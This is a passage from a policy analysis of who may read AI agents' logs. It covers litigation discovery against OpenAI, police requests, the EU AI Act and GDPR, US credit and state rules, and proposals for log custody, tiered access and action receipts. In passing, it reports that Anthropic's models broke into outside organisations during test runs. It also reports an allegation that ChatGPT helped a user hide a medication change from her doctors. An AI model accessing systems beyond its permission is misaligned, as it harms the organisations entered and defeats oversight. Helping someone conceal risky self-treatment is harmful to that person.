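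OpenAI offered to search the logs itself, which would have exposed far fewer users but required the plaintiffs to trust its results. In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, and asked the court to punish it (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI did not immediately comment (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*), though it has denied an earlier accusation that it destroyed data. The main copyright dispute was still awaiting a ruling in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Whether or not the accusation is true, a claimant who asked the housing agency to search its own logs for mistakes under version 14 would have the same difficulty checking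 the answer.

OpenAI also asked for logs of how the Times's own staff used AI, but Wang refused. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries for legally privileged material, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Wang also found the entries irrelevant to the central issue. Her two decisions are consistent, since the case is about what OpenAI's models do. But the Times could argue against handing over its own records, while the ChatGPT users had to rely mainly on OpenAI, which had its own reasons to keep the logs from the plaintiffs.

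### Police warrants and reports from the company

OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it receives from governments. "Content" requests, such as search warrants, are for what a user typed or uploaded and what the model replied. "Non-content" requests are for details such as a name, email address or payment record. OpenAI may also disclose data in an emergency if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

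| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Government content requests to OpenAI increased about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but in only one of the ten emergencies. Its rules for government requests require valid legal process except in emergencies (OpenAI, 2026), so a court has already approved the request for most conversations that the police obtain from the company. The counts for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, and those for 2026 from its *Trust & transparency*.

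These numbers are very small for a company with more than a billion weekly users, but they leave out conversations that police find on phones or laptops they have seized. OpenAI reports national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two content requests in that period, covering eight accounts. It says that agencies seeking data should ask the customer instead where possible. For an AI agent, the customer would often be the deployer, so the housing agency might receive a police request that never reached the developer.

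OpenAI discloses far more information without a government request than in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. That is about 160 times the number of government requests in the table for the same period. Some of the reports may have protected children who never used ChatGPT. The company, rather than a court, decides what to report.

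Users also request their own data in large numbers. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 1,633,986 requests for access worldwide in 2024. OpenAI denied 534 of them and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. As with immigration files, people asking for their own records outnumbered all other requesters. But users can make these requests through ChatGPT itself, so many may have been curious rather than in a dispute. The figures also don't cover people who appear in someone else's conversations.

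### Employers who keep what staff type

An employer that pays for an AI tool can often keep the conversations its staff have with it. In ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions, for instance, the subscribing organization's administrators decide how long OpenAI retains conversations, without having to ask OpenAI or a court. Those conversations may include details about the organization's customers as well as its staff.

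Financial firms also have legal reasons to keep some of this material. The lawyers on *AI compliance*, a podcast by the law firm Reed Smith (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), agree that a firm should keep conversations between its chatbot and the public. They are much less certain about tools that staff use internally. For example, a chatbot's output may count as an official record if it documents a compliance check, but may not if it is a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere. Some firms have responded by keeping staff exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot for longer, in case a regulator later decides that they should have kept them.

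So a firm may build a large record of its employees' work because it is unsure what the law requires. It could then use that record to assess staff. Nearly half the respondents to Chappidi and colleagues said their organisations used records of other systems this way. This does not show that managers routinely read Copilot conversations. The lawyers were describing what their clients keep, and nobody seems to have counted how often managers look at it.

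A developer's contractors may read conversations too. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users brought a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In another privacy case, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting terms under which it might disclose her prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Few ChatGPT users will have read those terms if they behave like the software shoppers who ignored licence agreements.

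### Families and the conversations of the dead

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, and she had opened another account. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the later dispute over whether the public could read her conversations.

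The plaintiffs evidently knew what was in the logs, because they proposed their own redactions. OpenAI wanted to keep all the logs sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation, and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December. Conversations about making weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now.

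Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. In more than a month, no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. The plaintiffs themselves had wanted to withhold potential sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor were central to the case.

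This is the closest of these cases to the claimant's, because the people seeking evidence had not used the AI system themselves. They were harmed by what a user did, and the record of that user's conversations helped them build a case against the company. But it took a lawsuit, and they had a provincial government on their side. Only OpenAI appears to have represented the shooter's privacy, and it was also defending itself against the claim that its replies had contributed to the killings. Publication could also expose other people the shooter may have written about, without giving them any say.

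Relatives may not need a company's permission if they can open the dead person's account or device. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and helped her hide this from her doctors (Colliander 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). The allegations are specific enough to suggest that her parents had at least some of the conversations, perhaps from her account or a device. The lawsuit makes public something she had apparently wanted to keep from her doctors, though her parents could reasonably reply that the secrecy contributed to her death.

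Relatives who cannot get into the account have a harder task. According to OpenAI (2026), parties to a civil dispute in the United States who want a user's data need a subpoena or court order from one of two California courts, or one from another state that a California court has endorsed. They should also provide an identifier such as the account's email address, because OpenAI may not be able to find the account from a name or phone number. If the user is on the other side of the same lawsuit, OpenAI may refuse the request until the requester has tried to get the data from that user. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing anything, where the law allows and it considers this appropriate. These rules protect living users from speculative requests, but a parent who doesn't know which email address a child used could struggle even to make a valid request.

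### What the chatbot cases can show about agents

There is much less public evidence about who has used AI agents' logs. The fullest example remains Anthropic's search of its own test runs. The 2025 preservation order probably covered some agents too, since it applied to businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. But the 20 million conversations the newspapers received did not include those customers' data. In finance, firms are still working out when an agent's activity becomes a record they have to keep.

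There is good evidence that a log of an agent is also a log of the staff and users around it. Chappidi and colleagues found organisations using system records to monitor employees, and police obtain chatbot logs because of what they reveal about the user. There is less direct evidence for affected people like the claimant, and the survey's 9 per cent figure even suggests that many systems record little about them.

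Agents could well change that. A chatbot user chooses what to type, but an agent opens files to do its job, as the benefits agent did with the hospital letter. Those files may describe people who have never heard of the agent.

For the same reason, the New York court's view of privacy doesn't easily apply to the claimant. The ChatGPT users sent their words to OpenAI voluntarily, whereas she gave the agency her hospital letter to support her claim and had no say in whether an agent read it. A judge might therefore give her more protection than a ChatGPT user. But she might also get less attention, because she isn't the agent's user and may not know that anyone has asked for the log.

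Removing names would help the claimant in some situations, but not in her own appeal. The newspapers didn't need to know who any user was, and a reporter looking for the back-pay mistake wouldn't either. But to win her appeal, the claimant has to show that a particular entry is hers and that the agent misread her wages. She couldn't prove either with a copy that left out her claim number and earnings.

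## Who the law lets read an agent's log

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require organisations to keep logs and will let regulators request them, but it entitles the housing claimant only to an explanation. The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a better chance of seeing part of her log entry. In the United States, her rights would depend on where she lives and what the agent decided.

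### What the AI Act makes organisations keep

Most of the relevant duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. An annex to the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including deciding whether someone qualifies for public benefits or should lose them, which covers the agency's agent. The developer of a listed system can argue that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. That argument would be hard to make for an agent that stops people's housing payments. A developer who makes it must document the assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it, according to the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

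The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the developer monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The listed purposes do not include helping an affected person check a decision.

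Article 12 names specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. The agency's log could therefore leave out the policy version or the action identifier without breaking an explicit rule. A regulator might still object, because Article 12 also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and nobody can trace a wrongful suspension to version 14 if the log doesn't record the policy version.

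Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the developer's duty, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. If the agency had an agreement under which the developer stored nothing, the developer's duty would add very little.

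Six months is a short time to keep logs that are supposed to reveal harm. Anthropic didn't find its models' January break-in until August. A company that kept its test runs for six months might have deleted the evidence by then. The claimant's entry dates from 6 March 2026, so if the six-month minimum had applied, the agency could have deleted it in early September, perhaps while she was still waiting for a hearing. She could argue that a suitable period for a benefits system has to last at least as long as an appeal, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

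Someone also has to be able to find the log. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### What regulators can ask for

The Act relies on national regulators called market surveillance authorities. Under Article 21, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, an authority that gives its reasons can demand access to the logs a developer controls. Article 26 doesn't explicitly give authorities the same power over a deployer's logs. It requires deployers to cooperate with any action the authorities take concerning the system, which probably leads to the same result but gives an agency deploying the system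 more room to argue about what cooperation involves.

Two regulators may have to share the housing case. If one company built both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, then under the 2026 amendments the EU's AI Office usually supervises that company, while the national authority still supervises the agency. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has up to four months to reply on whether it will, which is a long wait for a claimant who can't pay her rent.

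Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documentation under a separate rule, whose old and new wordings both appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. Under the old wording, such a body could request documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, it has had to ask that authority, which must, if necessary, obtain the material from the developer or deployer without undue delay.

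The change adds a step but widens the power in two ways. The new wording covers "information or documentation" instead of only "documentation", and it is no longer limited to the uses listed in the annex. This makes it easier to argue that a body can ask for logs. An equality body that suspected version 14 was hurting women who received back pay after maternity leave could ask the market surveillance authority for the agency's records. It could still approach the agency directly if another law allowed it. But the body would have to keep what it obtained under Article 77 confidential, so the claimant might never see the evidence that version 14 was wrong.

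### What the Act gives the claimant

Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This notice would at least correct a claimant who assumes that a human stopped her payments, but it does not have to include an action identifier or mention that a log exists.

She could then ask for an explanation. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person this right when a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not include the log, since Article 86 doesn't mention logs or copies of records. The agency could comply by writing her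 a letter.

The letter's usefulness depends on what counts as a main element. Either "The agent found earnings above the limit" or "the rules count back pay as earnings in the month it arrives" might qualify, but only the second would show her the mistake. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* similarly describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising other rights. Both readings support including the second sentence, but neither would let her check the letter against the entry. The agency would also be writing the letter after learning that she was unhappy.

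Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, it is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR has its own right to an explanation. But the GDPR right covers only automated decisions, so Article 86 could still help people whose case a human officially decided after reading what the agent produced. Many benefit decisions may be made this way.

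Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority might then investigate the agent, but it does not hear benefits appeals and can't decide what the claimant is owed.

### When these duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The rules on logging, retention and notice were due to apply to the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

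The right to an explanation should have applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, because it is not in the postponed part of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The law firm Cooley and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) both present 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general. But the official text sets that deadline in the paragraph about systems that predate the high-risk rules, so a new system that an agency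 starts using in 2028 should have to comply immediately.

The claimant's agency was running its agent in March 2026, so it could wait until 2030. It could also buy more copies in the meantime, because the amendments extend the delay to later units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. The agency might lose the extra time if the developer replaced the AI model inside the agent, as developers often do, and a regulator considered that a significant change.

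### Asking for her own data under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to the agency's log, just as it applies to a paper file. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them without giving a reason. The first copy is free, and the organisation normally has a month to reply, or three for a complicated request. In a 2023 case about a dentist's records, the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a patient could use this right to gather evidence for a lawsuit.

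Much of the housing entry is the claimant's personal data, including the suspension, the list of her files and the statement about her February earnings. In another 2023 case, about the credit agency CRIF, the court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. The copy can include extracts from documents or databases if the person needs them to exercise her rights. The claimant therefore has a good argument for seeing the exact words "No explanation on file", which she can contradict, rather than a summary.

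She has a weaker claim to the rest. Version 14 is a general rule and isn't about her. In 2014 the court ruled that the facts about an applicant in a residence-permit file were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not. The agency could make the same distinction here. The caseworker's instruction is mostly about the caseworker, who could use Article 15 to request it himself. That might be useful if his managers disciplined him over it.

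The closest case to an agent log concerned Pankki S, a Finnish bank. A customer who also worked there learnt that colleagues had looked at his customer data, and asked who had done so, when and why. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to the dates and purposes, but not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the court wanted the employees' rights taken into account. The claimant should similarly be able to learn when and why the agent opened her hospital letter, which is more than American patients get from an accounting of disclosures.

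The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court explained what this means in its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

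That kind of answer would suit the housing case well. If the agency had to tell the claimant that she would have been under the limit without the arrears in her February wages, she would know exactly what to dispute without seeing the log. The company in the Austrian case also wanted to protect trade secrets, and the court ruled that a business with this concern must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can have. The developer of the agent's model therefore couldn't refuse to disclose information just by calling its system confidential.

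But the ruling assumes that an organisation can find out how its system reached a result. A credit agency with a fixed formula can calculate what would have happened with different data. The housing agency may have little evidence beyond the agent's stated reason, which might not reflect how the model worked. It could run the agent again with the arrears removed, but a language model may give different answers to the same question, so a single run would not prove much.

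The agency could also deny that the decision was automated, since a caseworker started the task. The claimant could answer that nobody reviewed the suspension before it took effect. Even if someone had quickly approved it, the agency's argument might fail, because in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court treated the production of a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

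The GDPR leaves a large gap for her because it doesn't oblige the agency to make or keep the entry. Its rule against storing personal data for longer than necessary can even encourage the agency to delete it. National laws may also restrict access, for instance to protect a fraud investigation.

Requests for log entries could become easier to refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations reject a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the GDPR's right of access for purposes other than protecting her data. This might apply to someone who wants her log entry for a dispute about rent, depending on how courts read "abusing". The regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026 amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but did not change the right of access.

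### Platform workers and defective products

Two recent EU directives come closer to what the claimant wants, but neither covers her. Directives take effect through national laws, so the rights in them can start at different times in different countries.

The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. A platform that suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay for work must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a human review and must get a reasoned answer within two weeks. If the decision broke the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Courts can also order the platform to disclose relevant evidence.

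The directive deals with several of the problems the Uber drivers in that study had, although they worked in Britain, outside the EU. It puts the explanation, the review and the correction in the same procedure, with deadlines short enough to matter to someone without savings. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed that deadline, a worker generally can't rely on the directive alone in a claim against a private company.

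The new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, and does more to help injured people prove their case. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely. One of the directive's recitals extends the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required logging functions.

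The family suing Tesla could have asked for a presumption against the company if they had been in Europe under the directive and Tesla had wrongly said it had no crash data. They might still have needed the chip to show that the data existed.

The directive doesn't cover a missing housing payment, because it provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. The claimant might have a case if the suspension led to a medically recognised psychological injury. She would be suing the developer, and would have to show that the agent was defective, not just that the agency's rule was wrong. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which don't cover her agency's agent because they apply only to products that go on the market or into service after that date.

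The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had also proposed, would have fitted her case better. It would have let courts order both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and relied on national rules about which kinds of loss to compensate. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to make progress on it.

The table shows what each party could get in the housing case once the AI Act's high-risk rules applied to the agent. It leaves out the Platform Work Directive because the claimant isn't a platform worker.

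| Route | Agency | Regulator | Claimant | Does it cover the lost payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging and retention | The whole log, for at least six months | The developer's logs on request, and the agency's cooperation | Notice that a high-risk system took part | No |
| AI Act, explanation | Control over the wording of the letter | Nothing extra | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision | No, but the letter may help an appeal |
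| GDPR access | Some scope to withhold staff names and secrets | A data-protection authority can demand the information it needs | A copy of her own data, and the logic if the decision was automated | Only if a breach of the GDPR caused the loss |
| Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence from the developer, if she sues over a covered injury | No |
| Benefits appeal | A chance to defend the suspension | No role in most cases | Whatever national procedure makes the agency disclose | Yes |

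The routes that give her information can't restore the payment. National law decides what information, if any, she gets through the one route that can. She would probably have to make a GDPR request first and hope the answer arrived before the hearing.

### Credit decisions in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act or the GDPR. Courts can order companies to hand over logs during a lawsuit, as happened to OpenAI, but outside court people must rely on rules for particular kinds of decision. The oldest and clearest of these rules concern credit. A lender that refuses an application must send an "adverse-action notice" or tell the applicant how to get one. The notice gives the main reasons for the refusal, which under the federal Regulation B must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

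The applicant gets the lender's reasons but not the log, though the lender needs a good log to get those reasons right. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes the use of AI agents for identity and background checks in an American consumer credit product. It reports that most agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, kept logs that were adequate for debugging, but none natively produced a record of each decision that was fit for an adverse-action notice.

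The difficulty arose partly because several agents shared the work. One retrieved documents, another drew conclusions from them, and a third combined the results. To state the reasons for a refusal, the lender had to know which document had contributed which factor. The system had recorded the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match them to individual applicants. The team fixed this by attaching a case number to every call, which required changing each tool's interface. The resulting records satisfied an internal review.

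An internal audit also found that an outdated policy in the agents' document store had been causing them to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed checking. The claimant's problem with version 14 is similar, and she could not have discovered it from a notice that accurately listed the factors in her case.

The finding comes from one deployment, described by people who built it, so it doesn't show that every framework has this weakness or that human decisions leave better records. Before the lender used agents, its staff worked across several systems and wrote unstructured notes. Guda and colleagues report that the lender could reconstruct its reasons in some of those cases but not in others. The agents' records ended up more complete than the staff's, but only because a law made the lender care whether it could explain a refusal.

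Federal guidance on the subject has shrunk. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless those reasons were accurate. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, though Regulation B still contains the requirement. In April 2026 bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk but excluded generative and agentic AI, which they described as new and rapidly changing.

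### State rules and benefit hearings

California's rules cover more than credit. Regulations from the state's privacy agency apply to businesses that let automated tools replace human judgement in important decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. These businesses must tell people about the tool beforehand and, if asked, explain its logic and how they used its output. They have until 1 January 2027 to comply. State privacy law already lets Californians ask a business for the specific personal information it holds about them. These rules apply to companies above a certain size and not to government agencies, so they would help a rejected job applicant more than the claimant.

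The applicant would also benefit from a separate California rule that requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. That is long enough for a pattern of discrimination to emerge, but it also keeps applicants' details in employers' files for the whole period.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader in that it covered essential government services. As passed, it entitled people who received an unfavourable decision to learn the main reasons for it and the AI system's role in the decision, to correct inaccurate personal data, and to appeal to a human where technically feasible. They could not sue under the law themselves, because only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The legislature later delayed the law from February to June 2026, and pressure to rewrite it continued into that year. The original text is therefore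 better evidence of what rights lawmakers thought people should have in 2024 than of what rights people in Colorado have today.

Washington's attorney general made a narrower suggestion in November 2026. According to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*, the office's annual report on data breaches recommends that lawmakers require organisations using AI to inform residents if an agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation. Residents could hardly discover such access otherwise, as was the case for the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. The rule probably wouldn't cover the claimant's hospital letter, because the agency had given its agent permission to open her files.

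For an American in her position, the strongest protection comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that New York could not end a person's welfare payments without first giving her notice of the reasons and a chance to be heard. If an agent cut off such benefits at 16:53 on a Friday, with immediate effect, that would be hard to reconcile with the ruling. Some programmes also let people read the evidence. In Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, a claimant can examine her case file and every document the agency plans to use at the hearing. But an agency could argue that the agent's log is a technical record outside the case file, and it might choose not to rely on the log at the hearing.

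## Rules for custody, access and notice

None of these laws stops a benefits agency from telling the claimant more than the required minimum, and a legislature could require it to disclose more. Who gains from a log depends on who stores it, who may read which parts, whom the agency notifies, and what readers may do with what they find. Airlines have made similar choices about the recorders on their aircraft, and their rules offer a working precedent.

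### Who stores the log

Leaving the log with the deployer is cheap and creates no extra copies of the claimant's hospital letter. The agency's staff also know best what the entries mean. The arrangement fails if the agency deletes her entry, refuses to release it, or says it doesn't have it, as Tesla did with its crash data.

An independent custodian, such as an ombudsman or a public audit office, could receive a copy of each entry as the agent writes it. The claimant could then get her entry without relying on the agency. The custodian would hold only what the agency sent, and it would need secure storage, staff who understood the entries, and the authority to answer her without the agency's permission. Fujitsu held Horizon's audit data but had no such arrangement with the sub-postmasters.

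In a data trust, trustees decide how others may use the data, and they owe a duty to the people it describes. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts and other schemes that let users or their representatives make these decisions as possible protections against surveillance, but they don't work out the details. A trust for benefits claimants could refuse an insurer access but let a charity search thousands of log entries for mistakes. Worker Info Exchange played a somewhat similar role for Uber drivers.

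Deciding whom the trustees should serve is harder, because the log describes both the claimant and the caseworker. The claimant would like a tribunal to see the caseworker's hurried instruction, and the caseworker probably would not. If few claimants took an interest in choosing the trustees, the agency might end up choosing them.

The claimant could also hold a copy herself. The agency couldn't delete it, and it might contradict the agency's version, as the chip from the crashed Tesla did. But she might lose it, her entry alone wouldn't show how version 14 treated anyone else, and a landlord who knew she had it could insist on seeing it. Giving the agent's user a copy makes sense when people run agents for their own shopping or travel, but in the housing case the user is the caseworker, and a full copy would put claimants' medical letters on his laptop.

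An agency can combine these arrangements. It could keep the working log, send a sealed copy to a custodian for use in disputes, and give the claimant the part that concerns her.

### How much each reader sees

Chan and colleagues describe access to a log on two scales. The first is granularity, or level of detail. A reader may get only summary statistics, individual records without identifying details, or records that identify people. The second is quantity. A reader may get every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records that she can give a compelling reason to see.

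The housing log could offer something at each combination:

| | All records | Approved search | Justified request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregated** | Monthly suspensions under each version of the rules | Number of suspensions that involved back pay | Figures for one office after a complaint |
| **De-identified** | Every entry without names, for an approved researcher | Version 14 entries without names, for an auditor | One entry without names, for a developer fixing a fault |
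| **Identifiable** | The whole log, as the agency's technical staff may see it now | A list of everyone the agency should repay | ACT-20931, for the claimant or a tribunal |

Chan and colleagues would give each reader only as much access on both scales as a legitimate purpose requires. An investigator who wanted identifiable records about specific users would have to show a compelling need, get approval from a third-party adjudicator, or both. An auditor looking for the mistake in version 14 could therefore start with de-identified entries, and the agency would need names only when it had to repay people.

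Even summary statistics can identify someone. If a small office reports suspending one claimant in March, her neighbours may guess who it was. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible safeguard. It adds random noise to each statistic so that including or leaving out any one person makes little difference to what a reader can infer. For a simple count, a common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Noise of that size would barely affect a national total of 10,000 suspensions, but would make it hard to tell whether the small office had suspended one claimant or none. Each additional statistic reveals slightly more, so the agency would also need to limit how much they reveal in total.

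Removing names from individual entries offers less protection. Anyone who knew that the claimant had recently been in hospital and lost her housing payment on 6 March could probably recognise her entry.

If the agency decides which searches to approve, it can refuse a search for back pay because the result might be expensive. The custodian or an outside adjudicator should decide instead, although an adjudicator who approves every search would not protect anyone's privacy.

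### One identifier, several views

One version of a log entry is unlikely to suit everyone with a good reason to read it. Shi and DiFranzo propose deriving separate views from the same record. The developer's view can include the agent's detailed steps and errors. An auditor's view needs the policy version, the agent's permissions, the versions of the model and the software around it, and any times a human overrode the agent. The affected person's view should reveal only the action that involved her, the claimed basis for it, the organisation responsible and how she can get it corrected.

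Every view carries the same action identifier, so an auditor can look up ACT-20931 and compare the explanation the agency gave the claimant with what the agent did. This makes it harder for the agency to give an inaccurate explanation. Separate views also let the developer investigate why the model overlooked the phone note without learning whose note it was.

Somebody has to decide what each view includes, and the affected person's view may omit something she needs. The claimant could dispute "No explanation on file" using only the short view. But the items that Shi and DiFranzo suggest for her don't include the list of files the agent read, which shows that the agent opened the note of her phone call.

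Shi and DiFranzo recognise that a summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They argue that the body hearing the dispute should decide how much evidence is enough. The summary works best as a starting point, and the claimant or a tribunal should have the right to obtain more by quoting the identifier.

### A receipt for the person affected

The claimant can't quote an identifier that nobody has given her. The agency could solve this by sending a short receipt whenever its agent does something that affects a person's money, legal status or official records. Shi and DiFranzo list what an airline customer would need to challenge an agent's booking: an action identifier, the authority and policy behind the action, the current state of the booking, who reviews complaints, and what remedy is available. A receipt for the housing case could cover the same points:

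> On Friday 6 March 2026 at 16:53, an AI agent used by this agency marked your housing payment (claim 7731) for suspension. The recorded reason is that your February earnings were above the limit and no explanation was on file. The agent applied version 14 of the income rules, which counts back pay as earnings in the month you receive it. It read four records, including the note of your phone call on 2 March, and you can ask for the full list. Your payments will continue until 20 March. You can challenge the suspension by contacting the review team and quoting ACT-20931. Someone who has not worked on your case will reply within five working days and can cancel the suspension. We will keep the full record until any review or appeal is over.

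The receipt doesn't mention the hospital letter, because someone else in the household might open the envelope. It states how the rule treats back pay, because "version 14" alone would mean nothing to her. Indonesian households also seemed to gain more from rice cards that included the official price.

The two-week delay may help her more than anything else in the receipt, because it gives her time to respond before she loses any money. It also means the agency keeps paying anyone who isn't entitled to the money for two more weeks, and it may never recover some of those payments.

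Shi and DiFranzo add that people should be able to challenge what an employee's agent did without needing access to the agent software. They also say the contact point should lead to the record of the action, not to a general feedback queue. A receipt that gave only the agency's main telephone number would not meet this second requirement.

People would soon stop reading receipts if they got one every time an agent opened a file, so one receipt for the suspension is enough. Receipts can also go missing, as many of the Indonesian cards did. A deployer may also have no address for the person affected. If someone's booking agent cancels another passenger's ticket, the airline can notify that passenger much more easily than whoever runs the agent.

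### What readers may do with the log

A manager who opens the log entry to check the suspension also learns how quickly the caseworker works. A ban on using the log for secondary purposes would let the manager correct the suspension but not rank staff. It could also stop the agency from searching claimants' files for unrelated reasons. The ban would have to permit searches for faulty rules, because it could otherwise block the log's most valuable use.

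Such a ban is hard to enforce. A manager who has noticed that a caseworker is slow can't forget it, and may find another reason to discipline him. A later government could also repeal the ban and use the whole log.

Deletion is a stronger protection because no later government can search an entry that no longer exists. It also destroys evidence, including evidence of harms that take years to appear. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting different retention periods for different kinds of action, and preserving the relevant entries once a dispute begins. Preservation helps the claimant only if she finds out in time to start a dispute, so entries should be kept at least until her deadline to appeal has passed.

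The agency could also delete records in stages. It might remove names and medical letters after one year but keep the rule version, the type of income and the outcome for ten years. An auditor could still find that version 14 was wrong, but the agency might no longer know whom to repay.

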